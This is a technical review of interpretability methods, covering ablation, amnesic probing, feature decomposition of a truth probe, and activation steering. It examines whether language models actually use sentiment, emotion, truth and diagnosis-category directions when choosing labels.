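Even the drop to 50% in Qwen3-8B could have happened with sentiment still present in the activations. For example, a head might add the amounts along the ablated axis and one other direction, and answer "positive" if the total is above 10. If positive sentences have 11 along the axis and 2 along the other direction, and negative ones have 9 and −2, the totals are 13 and 7, and the head is always right. Removing the axis leaves totals of 2 and −2, so the head always answers "negative" and accuracy falls to 50% on a balanced set, even though the other direction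 still separates the sentences perfectly. The control of ablating a random direction wouldn't reveal this, because the average amount along a random direction would rarely be so large. Retraining the head on the altered activations would reveal it, as would setting the amount along the axis to its average (10 here) instead of zero.

Radwan's steering results give some reason to worry about this in practice. Adding the axis shifted the sentiment of the text that Llama and Mistral models generated but had no detectable effect in Qwen or Gemma models. Qwen3-8B had by far the largest ablation loss, yet its output didn't respond to the axis. Radwan describes the ablation as evidence about a direction in the model's representations, not about a circuit, which seems right. The result would be stronger if the same ablation had changed the models' answers to a prompt, as it did in Pythia.

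### Why a small effect does not prove that a concept is unused

If removing a direction does much more damage than a fair control does, the model probably uses something in that direction. Finding little damage is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it.

The removed direction may differ slightly from the model's real sentiment direction. If the two have a cosine similarity of $c$, a share $1 - c^2$ of the sentiment signal remains after removal. That share is about 2% at 0.991, but 47% at 0.726, the lowest agreement among the five methods. If the label depends only on the signal's sign, the remaining 47% may be enough to keep most labels the same.

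Removing sentiment from the word "superb" at layer 10 may have no effect if the model has already copied a summary of the clause to a comma by layer 5. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer solves this problem, but it leaves any sentiment that the model also represents along other directions.

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) reports an example of this with actions instead of labels. Removing a valence direction from Qwen3-4B changed 8.2% of its individual actions, compared with about 0.5% for a random direction. But the difference between the model's behaviour after good announcements and after bad ones barely shrank, from 0.313 to 0.303 on the paper's measure, so the model had some other way to tell good news from bad.

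The best-studied example of redundancy comes from predicting names, which isn't sentence classification. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, but the logit difference between the two names changed by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57, because eight other heads made up for the loss. Removing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

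Testing one component at a time can miss these backup heads. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component while the main components work. They therefore measure the effect of ablating each head with the main heads present and again with them removed, and look for heads whose effect grows.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that labelled statements true or false, a task much closer to sentence classification. One or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. Of 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 52 counteracted them in proportion to the strength of the neurons' signal, even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues had picked components linked to words for truth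 and falsity, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Suppose the main neuron adds 5 to the score and one such component subtracts 2 in response. Removing the neuron also removes the opposition, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. Whether backups switch on or opposition disappears, an ablation can make a component look less important than it was.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used the same name task and model to test features from a sparse autoencoder. Each feature was most active when one particular name was the right answer. Removing a single feature lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts with its name, so these features did contribute. But removing fifteen together lowered the average logit difference over all prompts only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still got 98.4% of the answers right.

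Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways. It may well have them, but this experiment is weaker evidence of that than it seems. Each prompt has one right name, so most of the fifteen features had little to do with any given prompt. The ten strongest features belonged to ten different names out of sixteen. If each feature affected only the prompts for its own name, removing all ten should lower the average by about 0.42 (10/16 × 0.67). The actual fall was 0.39, which can be explained without any extra compensation. The 98.4% does show that a feature can contribute to an answer without contributing enough of the margin to change it. The fifteen features together explained only 31% of the variance in the activation, so other features could also have supported the right name.

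The effect of an ablation can also depend on how the prompt is worded, so an estimate of a feature's importance from one wording may not hold for another. When Munigety rephrased the prompts, the features stayed strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42.

Editing the text avoids some of these problems because it changes the concept before any part of the model can copy it. If editing the sentiment words had no effect, that result would still need careful interpretation, because the rest of the review may express the same opinion.

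## Emotion and truth: what a probe reads and what the label needs

Emotion is close to sentiment but not the same. For example, "I cried for the last half hour and I'd go again tomorrow" is a sad text but a positive review. Probes can detect emotions in a sentiment classifier's activations, and can distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations, but the labels a model assigns may not depend on emotion or truth.

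### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of whether a model uses what a probe can read. They removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. The six properties they tested were mostly grammatical, such as a word's part of speech.

To remove a property, they used *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats this until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common value. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the model the correct value of the property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

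Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (grammatical role) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
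| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. But BERT's input included the word it was predicting, so the task was close to copying. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, about a point more than random removal did. So a model may use a property slightly in one task and not at all in another.

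The top row of the table is much harder to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 of them wrecks the model. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties, and for two of them random removal did more damage than INLP. They then tried two methods that remove only one direction for each value of the property, which is 41 directions for dependency labels. *Mean projection* removes the difference between the average activation for one value and the average for the rest. *LEACE* provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the property afterwards. Removing the dependency labels now lowered performance by about 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point. The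 conclusion that BERT uses dependency labels still held, but most of the original 87-point loss came from general damage to the model.

Removing too little is just as misleading. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, removed the one direction that a probe had found, and trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. Suppose an activation holds a property twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the first probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second. If the later layers use the first coordinate, the model fails even though the activation still holds the property. If they use the second, the removal has no effect on the model's performance, even though the model depends on the property. In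 one pretrained model, removing the single direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%. After Jiang kept removing directions until linear probes failed, the same model lost almost all its accuracy.

### Eight emotion directions

Khan and colleagues applied this kind of test to sentiment labels in their two Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They started from 7,417 texts, each labelled with one of eight emotions: joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear or disgust. Each emotion's direction is the average activation on its texts minus the mean of the other seven emotions' averages. The eight directions add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. In each model, the researchers chose the layer where the directions best identified emotions, without using any sentiment labels.

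Each text then has eight scores, the projections of its activation onto the eight directions. A probe given only these scores labelled the sentiment of tweets correctly 88.66% of the time in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger one. Accuracy was 53% to 54% with random directions, and 91.70% and 93.46% with the whole activation. On SST-2 sentences, accuracy with the emotion scores was lower, at 81.88% and 79.13%, about 7 and 12 points below the whole activation.

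The models' labels for the same tweets were right only 85.88% and 89.81% of the time. A probe on eight numbers therefore did better than the model it read them from, so the model didn't use at least some of the sentiment information in those numbers when it chose a label. Khan and colleagues found further evidence of this when they trained a classifier on the smaller model's preference between "positive" and "negative" together with the emotion scores. It reached 92.14%, 6.26 points more than a classifier trained on the preference alone. Some of that gain was specific to tweets. On 20,000 Amazon reviews, the same classifier gained only 0.52 points, and the larger model's version lost 0.30.

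The steering results depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the directions. They combined the eight emotions into one valence direction (the four pleasant ones minus the four unpleasant ones), added or subtracted it at up to 5% of the activation's length, and measured the change in the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". The raw direction had less effect than the most effective of 50 random directions, probably because it contained a good deal of a single component that accounts for over 99% of the variance in activations on emotionally neutral text. In the smaller model, removing that component raised the valence direction's cosine similarity with the sentiment direction for tweets from 0.076 to 0.717.

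The cleaned direction had a larger effect than all 50 random ones at every strength, in both models and on both kinds of text. At full strength in the larger model, it shifted the log-probability difference on tweets by 1.21, which multiplies the odds of "positive" by more than three. The most effective random direction shifted it by 0.59, and the sentiment direction itself by 1.31. Steering shows only that a model is sensitive to a direction, so the researchers also tried removal.

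### Matching the energy of a removal

Removing the whole emotion space lowered accuracy on 600 tweets by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one. Removing a random seven-dimensional space lowered it by only 0.78 and 0.46 points. But removing the emotion space also changed the activations much more. A random seven-dimensional space holds on average 7/2048, or 0.34%, of the squared length of a 2,048-dimensional activation, whereas the emotion space held 8.10% in the larger model.

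The scaling that Khan and colleagues used to correct for this has four steps, which they carried out separately for each text:

1. Remove a random seven-dimensional space. For each token, divide the squared length of the change by the squared length of the original activation, then average over the tokens. This is the target energy.
2. Remove only a fraction $\beta$ of the emotion component, $h' = h - \beta\,QQ^\top h$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the emotion space.
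3. Adjust $\beta$ until this change has the target energy.
4. Compare the labels. The accuracy lost through the emotion removal, minus the accuracy lost through the random removal, is the *excess loss*. Average it over 50 random spaces.

The researchers found $\beta$ by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. Since the energy grows with $\beta^2$, there is also a formula:

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{E_{\text{random}}}{E_{\text{emotion}}}}.$$

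Putting in the average energies gives $\sqrt{0.77/4.66} \approx 0.41$ for the smaller model and $\sqrt{0.35/8.10} \approx 0.21$ for the larger. These figures are rough because $\beta$ differs from text to text. The matched removal therefore left about 60% of the emotion component in place in the smaller model and about 80% in the larger, which matters a great deal for interpreting the results.

| Texts | Model | Excess loss (points) | 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
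|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.5B | 2.39 | 1.21 to 3.67 | 0.002 |
| Tweets | 3B | 1.10 | 0.22 to 2.05 | 0.042 |
| SST-2 | 0.5B | 0.66 | −0.10 to 1.49 | 0.298 |
| SST-2 | 3B | 0.57 | 0.12 to 1.09 | 0.110 |

The researchers made eight comparisons, four of them with the neutral component removed from the emotion directions, so at least one was fairly likely to look significant by chance. They corrected the p-values for this using Holm's method. After correction, all four tweet effects are significant and none of the SST-2 effects are. The evidence for the larger model is weak even on tweets, because the 1.10-point effect amounts to about seven tweets out of 600 and a stricter set of intervals for the same data includes zero. The researchers had also looked at these tweets in earlier experiments, and they call the analysis exploratory.

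One could also equalise the two by keeping the full emotion removal, instead of shrinking it, and enlarging the random space until it changed as much energy. This would take about 42 random dimensions in the smaller model and 166 in the larger, and would directly test the losses of more than 9 points. The matched figures show that partly removing the emotion space does somewhat more harm than an equally large random change, but they give little evidence of how much the models would lose without the whole space.

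### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction can also mix parts that affect the label with parts that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They told the model to label short factual statements, on topics such as cities, inventors or chemical elements, as True or False, and to answer *incorrectly*. The model followed this instruction poorly. In a sample of 800 statements, it answered True to 710, and 40% of its answers were factually correct. The probe separated true statements from false ones much better, scoring a random true statement higher than a random false one 98% of the time.

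The researchers applied a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to the activation at the last token of the prompt. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i$, the score of a probe with weights $w$ splits into one term per feature:

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i).$$

They ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking uses the size of $w^\top d_i$, which measures how well a feature lines up with the probe. The second uses the average size of $\partial M/\partial f_i$, where $M$ is the logit difference between True and False. This measures how much a tiny change in the feature's strength would change $M$.

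The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100, and 22 of their top 200. This overlap of about 12% is far more than chance would give (2 or 3 of the top 200), but most of the features the probe weights heavily are not the ones the answer is most sensitive to.

Next they ablated features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation, which preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Features near the top of only the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and random features flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. In a stricter test, they ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. The gap narrowed, with shared features flipping 12.2% of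 the answers and probe-only features 8.5%.

A flip here means that $M$ changes sign. Because $M$ is only the difference between two scores, it would have a sign even if the ablation had damaged the model so badly that it output neither True nor False. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also counted how many outputs were still True or False, and in every condition all of them were. This rules out that kind of breakdown but not subtler damage, since a model that answered True or False at random would also pass this check.

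The comparison with random features does little to rule out subtler damage, because nearly all the features of a sparse autoencoder have a strength of zero on any given text, and removing those changes nothing. The 16 features that align best with the probe are a better comparison. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, against 5.7% for the shared features, but flipped only half as many answers.

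Neither ranking was much use alone. Removing the top 16 features in the sensitivity ranking flipped only 5.4% of the answers. The alignment ranking ignores strength. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 contributes 1.5. When the researchers picked 16 features by their contribution to the score, removing them flipped 17.6% of the answers, about as many as removing the probe's entire direction (18.1%). So the probe had found a direction that affects the answer, but the features best aligned with that direction aren't necessarily the ones that affect the answer most.

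These features seem to have to do with truth, not just with a habit of answering True. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The model had given far fewer False answers to begin with, so the difference in rates is smaller, with 12% of the True answers flipping and 4% of the False ones. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which is only possible if at least 70 of those 86 statements were true. Yet most of the statements the model had originally called True were false. If the features had only made the model more likely to answer True, removing them should have flipped its answers about false statements just as readily.

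Conversely, a model can use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports that patching some tokens in an image model that counts objects changed the model's count, even though a probe recovered the count poorly from those tokens.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

After any of these removals, some of the concept may remain, and something else may have been removed with it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) devised a score for each problem. They tested this on BERT, which had to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb should match the number of the subject ("boy"), not that of the nearer noun ("keys"). They trained separate *validation probes* for the two numbers, using sentences in which neither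 predicts the other. They then intervened on the subject's number and applied the probes to the resulting activations.

*Completeness* measures how close the validation probe's output comes to what the intervention was supposed to produce. If the aim is to turn singular into plural, the probe should give plural a probability of 1. If the aim is to remove number altogether, it should give each value the same probability. For a removal with $k$ possible values, completeness is

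$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\mathrm{TVD},$$

where TVD is the total variation distance between the probe's output and that even split. Suppose the probe still gives singular a probability of 0.8 after a removal. The distance from an even split is 0.3, so $C = 1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$.

*Selectivity* ($S$) measures how little the probe for the other property changes, on a scale where 1 means no change and 0 the largest possible one. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two:

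$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

With a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5, reliability is $0.9/1.4 \approx 0.64$, a little below the ordinary average of 0.70. Reliability is lower because it is a harmonic mean, which reduces the score of an intervention that does much better on one measure than on the other. For example, an intervention that changes nothing is perfectly selective, but its completeness and therefore its reliability are close to zero.

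The table gives the best scores in BERT's final layer for four of the six methods tested.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Swaps the value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Swaps the value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

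In layers 1 to 9 the nonlinear swaps were the most reliable, and in the last three layers AlterRep was. The two removal methods came last almost everywhere, even though one of them, INLP, uses the same probes as AlterRep. INLP flattens the activation onto each probe's boundary, while AlterRep moves it to the other side. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal itself is the problem. An activation changed from singular to plural resembles those from real sentences with plural subjects, but one with number removed has no such counterpart, because every English noun has a number. This also casts some doubt on the low scores, because the validation probes had not been trained on such activations and may have misclassified them. Still, for a concept like sentiment, the results are a reason to prefer swapping positive for negative, as patching does, over deleting sentiment.

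Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, report better scores with a method that needs no probe to choose its direction. It moves the activation in small steps in the direction that most increases the logit of the wanted word (such as "are") minus the logit of the current word ("is"). On the same kind of sentences, its reliability was 0.87 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.89 in the small Pythia-70M, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep. It also did well on most of the other grammatical tasks in the paper.

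A high reliability score doesn't make this method a test of whether the model relies on a concept. The method selects changes because they alter the output, so the output will change whether or not the model normally uses the concept. It would turn "positive" into "negative" even in a sentiment classifier that used only exclamation marks. A changed label is evidence of reliance only if the researcher chose the intervention without using the label.

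### Emotion or just sentiment?

By these standards, the energy-matched emotion removal was neither complete nor selective. It left most of the emotion component in place, and it removed sentiment along with the rest. Khan and colleagues measured the overlap between emotion and sentiment, defining the sentiment direction as the difference between the average activations on positive and negative texts. Between 41% and 67% of that direction's squared length lay inside the emotion space, depending on the model, the dataset and the treatment of the neutral component. Random seven-dimensional spaces contained about 1% or less.

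That overlap might explain the whole excess loss on tweets. Removing a fraction $\beta$ of the emotion space shrinks the gap between the average positive and the average negative text, measured along the sentiment direction, by $\beta$ times the overlap. For tweets, the gap shrinks by $0.41 \times 0.59 \approx 24\%$ in the smaller model and $0.21 \times 0.57 \approx 12\%$ in the larger. The excess losses, 2.39 and 1.10 points, are in about the same proportion, as they would be if the models used only sentiment, not whether a pleasant text was joyful or grateful. Two models are far too few to establish this, and SST-2 fits less well, because its overlaps were only moderately lower (50% and 41%) but the smaller model's excess loss was just over a quarter of its excess loss on tweets.

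Khan and colleagues therefore don't claim that the models use specifically emotional information to choose the label. But losses of one or two points don't show that emotion hardly matters either, because the researchers removed only a fraction of the component, at one layer, and the models may hold the same information elsewhere, as they often do with sentiment.

Splitting the emotion space would be more informative. A researcher could remove only the part that lies along the sentiment direction, then only the remaining six dimensions, each with its own matched control. If the second removal did no more harm than a random one, that would suggest the models use only how pleasant an emotion is. Texts in which emotion and sentiment disagree, such as praise for a film that made the reviewer cry, would also test this. A classifier that treats sadness as a sign of negative sentiment should misclassify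 more of them than equally favourable reviews of comedies.

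## Diagnosis categories in clinical text: adding a concept's direction

Khan and colleagues steered their models with emotion directions and then removed those directions. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, relied mainly on steering. They asked 11 open models which type of disease a hospital discharge summary was about, added a direction for the right type to the activations, and measured whether this made the right answer more probable. The texts are far longer than a sentence, but the label is again a single token.

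### Building a direction for each type of disease

After a hospital stay, a trained coder assigns diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Vaidyanathan and colleagues used only the main code and grouped the codes into 17 broad categories, called chapters, such as circulatory or digestive diseases. This gave them 8,617 labelled summaries, with at most 1,000 per chapter.

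For each summary, they averaged the residual-stream activations over all its tokens and used a sparse autoencoder to turn the average into a list of feature strengths $z$. The direction for chapter $C$, which they call a *clinical concept center*, is

$$v_C = W^{dec}\,(\bar z_C - \bar z_{\text{rest}}),$$

where $\bar z_C$ is the average list for summaries in the chapter and $\bar z_{\text{rest}}$ the average for all the others. Features that are equally strong inside and outside the chapter cancel out.

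The features behind these directions respond to more than disease names. In the Qwen models, the ten features that best identified a chapter were all active on that chapter's full summaries, but on average only 2.0 to 2.7 were active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction". Text length doesn't explain the difference, because on average 0.3 to 0.6 were active on summaries from the neighbouring chapter.

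### Seventeen letters

The prompt contains the summary, a list of the chapters as options A to Q, and an instruction to answer with a letter. The summary includes the section that states the discharge diagnosis, so the task is largely to match a named disease to its category. The researchers tested whether the output responded to the direction for the *correct* chapter by adding it at the final token before the answer, scaled to length one and multiplied by a strength $\alpha$.

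They tried strengths $\alpha$ of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, positive and negative, at every layer. With so many settings, the best one would look good partly by luck, so they used half of the summaries to build the directions and choose the layer and strength, and the other half to measure the effect. In the table, "pt" marks models with only general pretraining and "it" marks models trained to follow instructions. The last column is the gain minus the average effect of random directions of the same length.

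| Model | Layer | Strength | Probability of right letter before | Gain in points (95% interval) | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23 | 30 | 37.6% | 6.85 (6.52 to 7.19) | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 19 | 10 | 46.5% | 5.15 (4.75 to 5.55) | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32 | 3 | 42.2% | 6.92 (6.45 to 7.39) | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 30 | 58.1% | 4.06 (3.64 to 4.47) | 5.7 |
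| II-Medical-8B | 24 | 100 | 11.1% | 7.80 (6.95 to 8.67) | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 8 | 100 | 9.9% | 0.58 (0.53 to 0.62) | 4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 8 | 100 | 44.3% | 1.54 (1.15 to 1.94) | 1.1 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 6 | 100 | 48.3% | 0.57 (0.30 to 0.84) | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 5 | 100 | 32.1% | 0.15 (−0.05 to 0.36) | 3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 2 | 100 | 55.3% | 0.14 (−0.05 to 0.36) | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 11 | 100 | 49.6% | 1.93 (1.54 to 2.31) | 2.5 |

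The gain is clear in all five Qwen-family models. It is much smaller in the Gemma family, where the interval includes zero for two models. II-Medical-8B is a special case because without steering it gave the same letter for about 98% of the summaries. The gains are average changes in probability, so they don't show how many labels changed.

The prompt, as printed in the paper, also pairs 11 of the 17 chapter names with the wrong ICD-9 code range. For example, option H is labeled circulatory diseases but lists the respiratory codes, 460–519. A heart attack has code 410, so it belongs under H by name but under G by number. The paper used the same prompt with and without steering, so this mismatch can't have produced the gains by itself, but it may have made the models' predictions less certain and therefore easier for steering to change.

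### What the four controls rule out

Each control changes one component of the experiment and keeps the rest.

A search through thousands of features might produce a helpful direction from any grouping of the summaries. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues shuffled the chapter labels among the summaries before building the directions. If the shuffled directions worked as well as the originals, the effect would not depend on the diagnoses. This is a good control because the shuffled directions still come from clinical text, but the paper gives no classification figures for it.

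Pushing a model towards any medical content might also help, so the researchers added the direction of a wrong chapter and measured the probability of the right letter. They again give no classification figures, but they report a similar test in which three models wrote out a diagnosis for 1,624 summaries. Adding the right chapter's direction at every generated token raised the share of correct diagnoses by 1.1, 2.3 and 1.2 percentage points. Random directions didn't help, and the directions of wrong chapters did worse than random ones. The gains are small, and the one for the Gemma model isn't significant by itself. In Qwen3-8B-Base, 74 answers changed, for a net gain of 18 correct diagnoses.

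Adding random directions of the same length, a control for the effect of disturbance alone, lowered the probability of the right letter by 3.5 points in Gemma-3-4B-pt and by 3.2 points in Gemma-3-27B-pt. Nearly all of the "gain over random" for these two models therefore comes from this drop. In MedGemma-4B-it, adding random directions helped slightly more than adding the right chapter's direction, perhaps because the model's autoencoder had been trained on a different model.

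The last control tests whether steering merely raises the score of the label's letter. A language model's final step multiplies the activation by an *unembedding matrix*, which has one row for each token. Adding the row for "H" to the activation raises the score of H directly, without involving a diagnosis. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the chapter directions were almost at right angles to the letters' rows (a cosine similarity of 0.003), and adding the rows didn't reproduce the gain, so the directions are not just copies of those rows.

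However, later layers could still turn some other direction into a preference for H. A stricter test is to fix the direction and change which letter stands for which category. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on four models that judged behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. Under the original letters, steering raised the target's log-probability relative to its rival's by 4.63. Across five different reassignments, most of this effect followed the letter. The target's old letter still gained 3.00 to 4.13 over the rival's old letter, while the intended category gained between −0.97 and 2.18.

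This problem almost disappeared when Gao and colleagues took the direction from activations that came before the answer options. It is also less likely to affect the clinical directions, which come from the summaries alone and so include no answer letters. Still, circulatory disease was option H in every prompt, and reordering the options would be an easy way to check for the problem.

### Why a bigger push stops working

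The next table shows the change in the correct letter's probability, in percentage points, at one layer of each model. The "plain" column uses the difference between average activations, without the autoencoder.

| Strength | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base, plain | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | II-Medical-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.6 | +0.2 | – | +0.1 |
| 10 | +1.7 | +0.3 | +0.9 | – |
| 30 | +3.8 | −0.5 | −5.3 | +3.0 |
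| 100 | +0.3 | −15.9 | −35.3 | +7.3 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe a rise and fall in every model. But in seven of the eleven, the best strength was the largest one tested, so those models may not have reached their peak.

The fall comes partly from the rescaling step that language models apply before each layer and before the output. It divides the activation by roughly its own length, so a very long added vector crowds out everything else:

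$$\frac{h + \alpha v}{\|h + \alpha v\|} \;\to\; \frac{v}{\|v\|} \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty.$$

Suppose the text's activation $h$ has length 20, and the added direction $v$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $h$. After their sum is rescaled to length 1, the part that comes from the text has length $20/\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.89$ at a strength of 10, but only 0.20 at a strength of 100. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that as the strength grows without limit, the output comes to depend only on the added direction and not on the text.

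Other tokens can become more probable than the right letter well before that. In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that most tokens' probabilities rise, peak and then fall as the steering strength grows, because the few tokens most strongly associated with the direction take up more and more of the probability. When they steered real models strongly towards "medical", the most probable next tokens included "cardiovascular" and "neurological". Steering strongly towards "circulatory" may likewise make a word such as "cardiac" more probable than the letter H.

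### Readable at every depth, steerable at some

The chapters were about equally easy to tell apart at every depth of the models, but the effect of steering varied far more between layers. In Qwen3-8B-Base, going from the weakest to the strongest setting changed the right letter's probability by 0.283 at the responsive layers, but by only 0.022 near the layer where the chapters were most separable. A researcher who used a probe to choose the layer would have found almost no effect. Probes are sometimes better guides. In speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports a correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit of almost exactly zero in one setting and 0.64 in another.

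Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, suggests one explanation, which is that a concept can be present in a form that the model's output step can't yet use. In Gemma-2-2B, a small network could predict the next item in a sequence, such as a day of the week, with over 90% accuracy from layer 5. When Billa applied the model's own output step to the intermediate activations, it got none right until layer 18. Steering had no effect at the middle layer but worked at late ones.

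That can't be the whole explanation for the clinical directions, which are nearly at right angles to the letters' directions. Later layers have to convert "circulatory" into "H", so the push must come early enough for them to do so. But if it comes too early, it may fade. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a push at a single layer disappeared after a few more layers, while pushes over a range of layers lasted to the output.

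Vaidyanathan and colleagues think steering works best where a model is turning its internal result into an answer. This fits the Qwen models, whose best layers for steering were roughly 60% to 85% of the way through the model, but all six Gemma models responded best to steering in the first third of their layers.

The choice of strengths may explain part of this. Activations tend to grow with depth, so the same strength can be a large push in an early layer and a negligible one in a later layer. At the layers used for written diagnoses, the typical difference between chapters had a length of 18.1 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B-it. A strength of 100 is over five times the Qwen length but about 15% of the Gemma length, so the sweep may have been too weak to move the Gemma models except in their early layers. Comparing depths fairly would require scaling the strengths to each layer's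 activations, and even that can fail. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), one set of coefficients pushed about 2.5 times harder at layer 24 than at layer 22, and the output broke down.

### Does the unsteered model use the direction?

As with the emotion directions, moving the label by steering doesn't prove that the model uses the direction on ordinary text. Suppose a classifier's score for H is

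$$a + \max(0,\; b - 10),$$

where $a$ is the evidence it normally uses and $b$ is the amount of the circulatory direction, which stays between −5 and 5 on real summaries. The second term is then always zero. Adding 30 to $b$ raises the score by at least 15 and changes the label, but removing $b$ from a real summary changes nothing. All four controls could miss this, because none of them need raise $b$ above 10.

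Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions produce activations unlike natural ones. This divergence is often harmless, but they also construct networks in which it activates a hidden pathway, so that the intervention seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted such pathways in pretrained models and found that interventions optimised for their effect use them when they are the easier route to that effect. The clinical directions weren't optimised for their effect, although the layer and strength of the intervention were.

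One way to narrow the gap is to keep the size of the added vector within the natural range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then added a steering vector to restore the task. The tasks were putting verbs into the past tense (Qwen2.5-7B) and translating English into Spanish (Llama-3.1-8B). The vectors had 54% and 82% of the effect of patching in activations from a correct prompt at all the remaining layers, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference in activations between the two prompts. At natural length, their effect fell to 0.7% and 1.7%.

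The clinical study does better on this test, at least in Qwen3-8B-Base. Adding a direction at a strength of 10, only about 0.55 times the typical difference between chapters, produced a gain of 1.7 points, nearly half of the 3.8 points at a strength of 30. The effect therefore doesn't require very large additions. However, the directions come from averages over whole summaries but are added at the final token, where the amount naturally present may be different.

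Another of the study's experiments suggests that the model doesn't rely only on the right chapter's direction to reach the answer. Telling Qwen3-8B-Base that it was a specialist in the right field increased the amount along that direction by only about 1.2, yet accuracy rose by 5.9 points. Steering at a strength of 3 raised the right letter's probability by just 0.6 points. Most of the role's benefit therefore probably didn't come from the change along this direction, though the comparison is rough because the measures differ and the layers may too.

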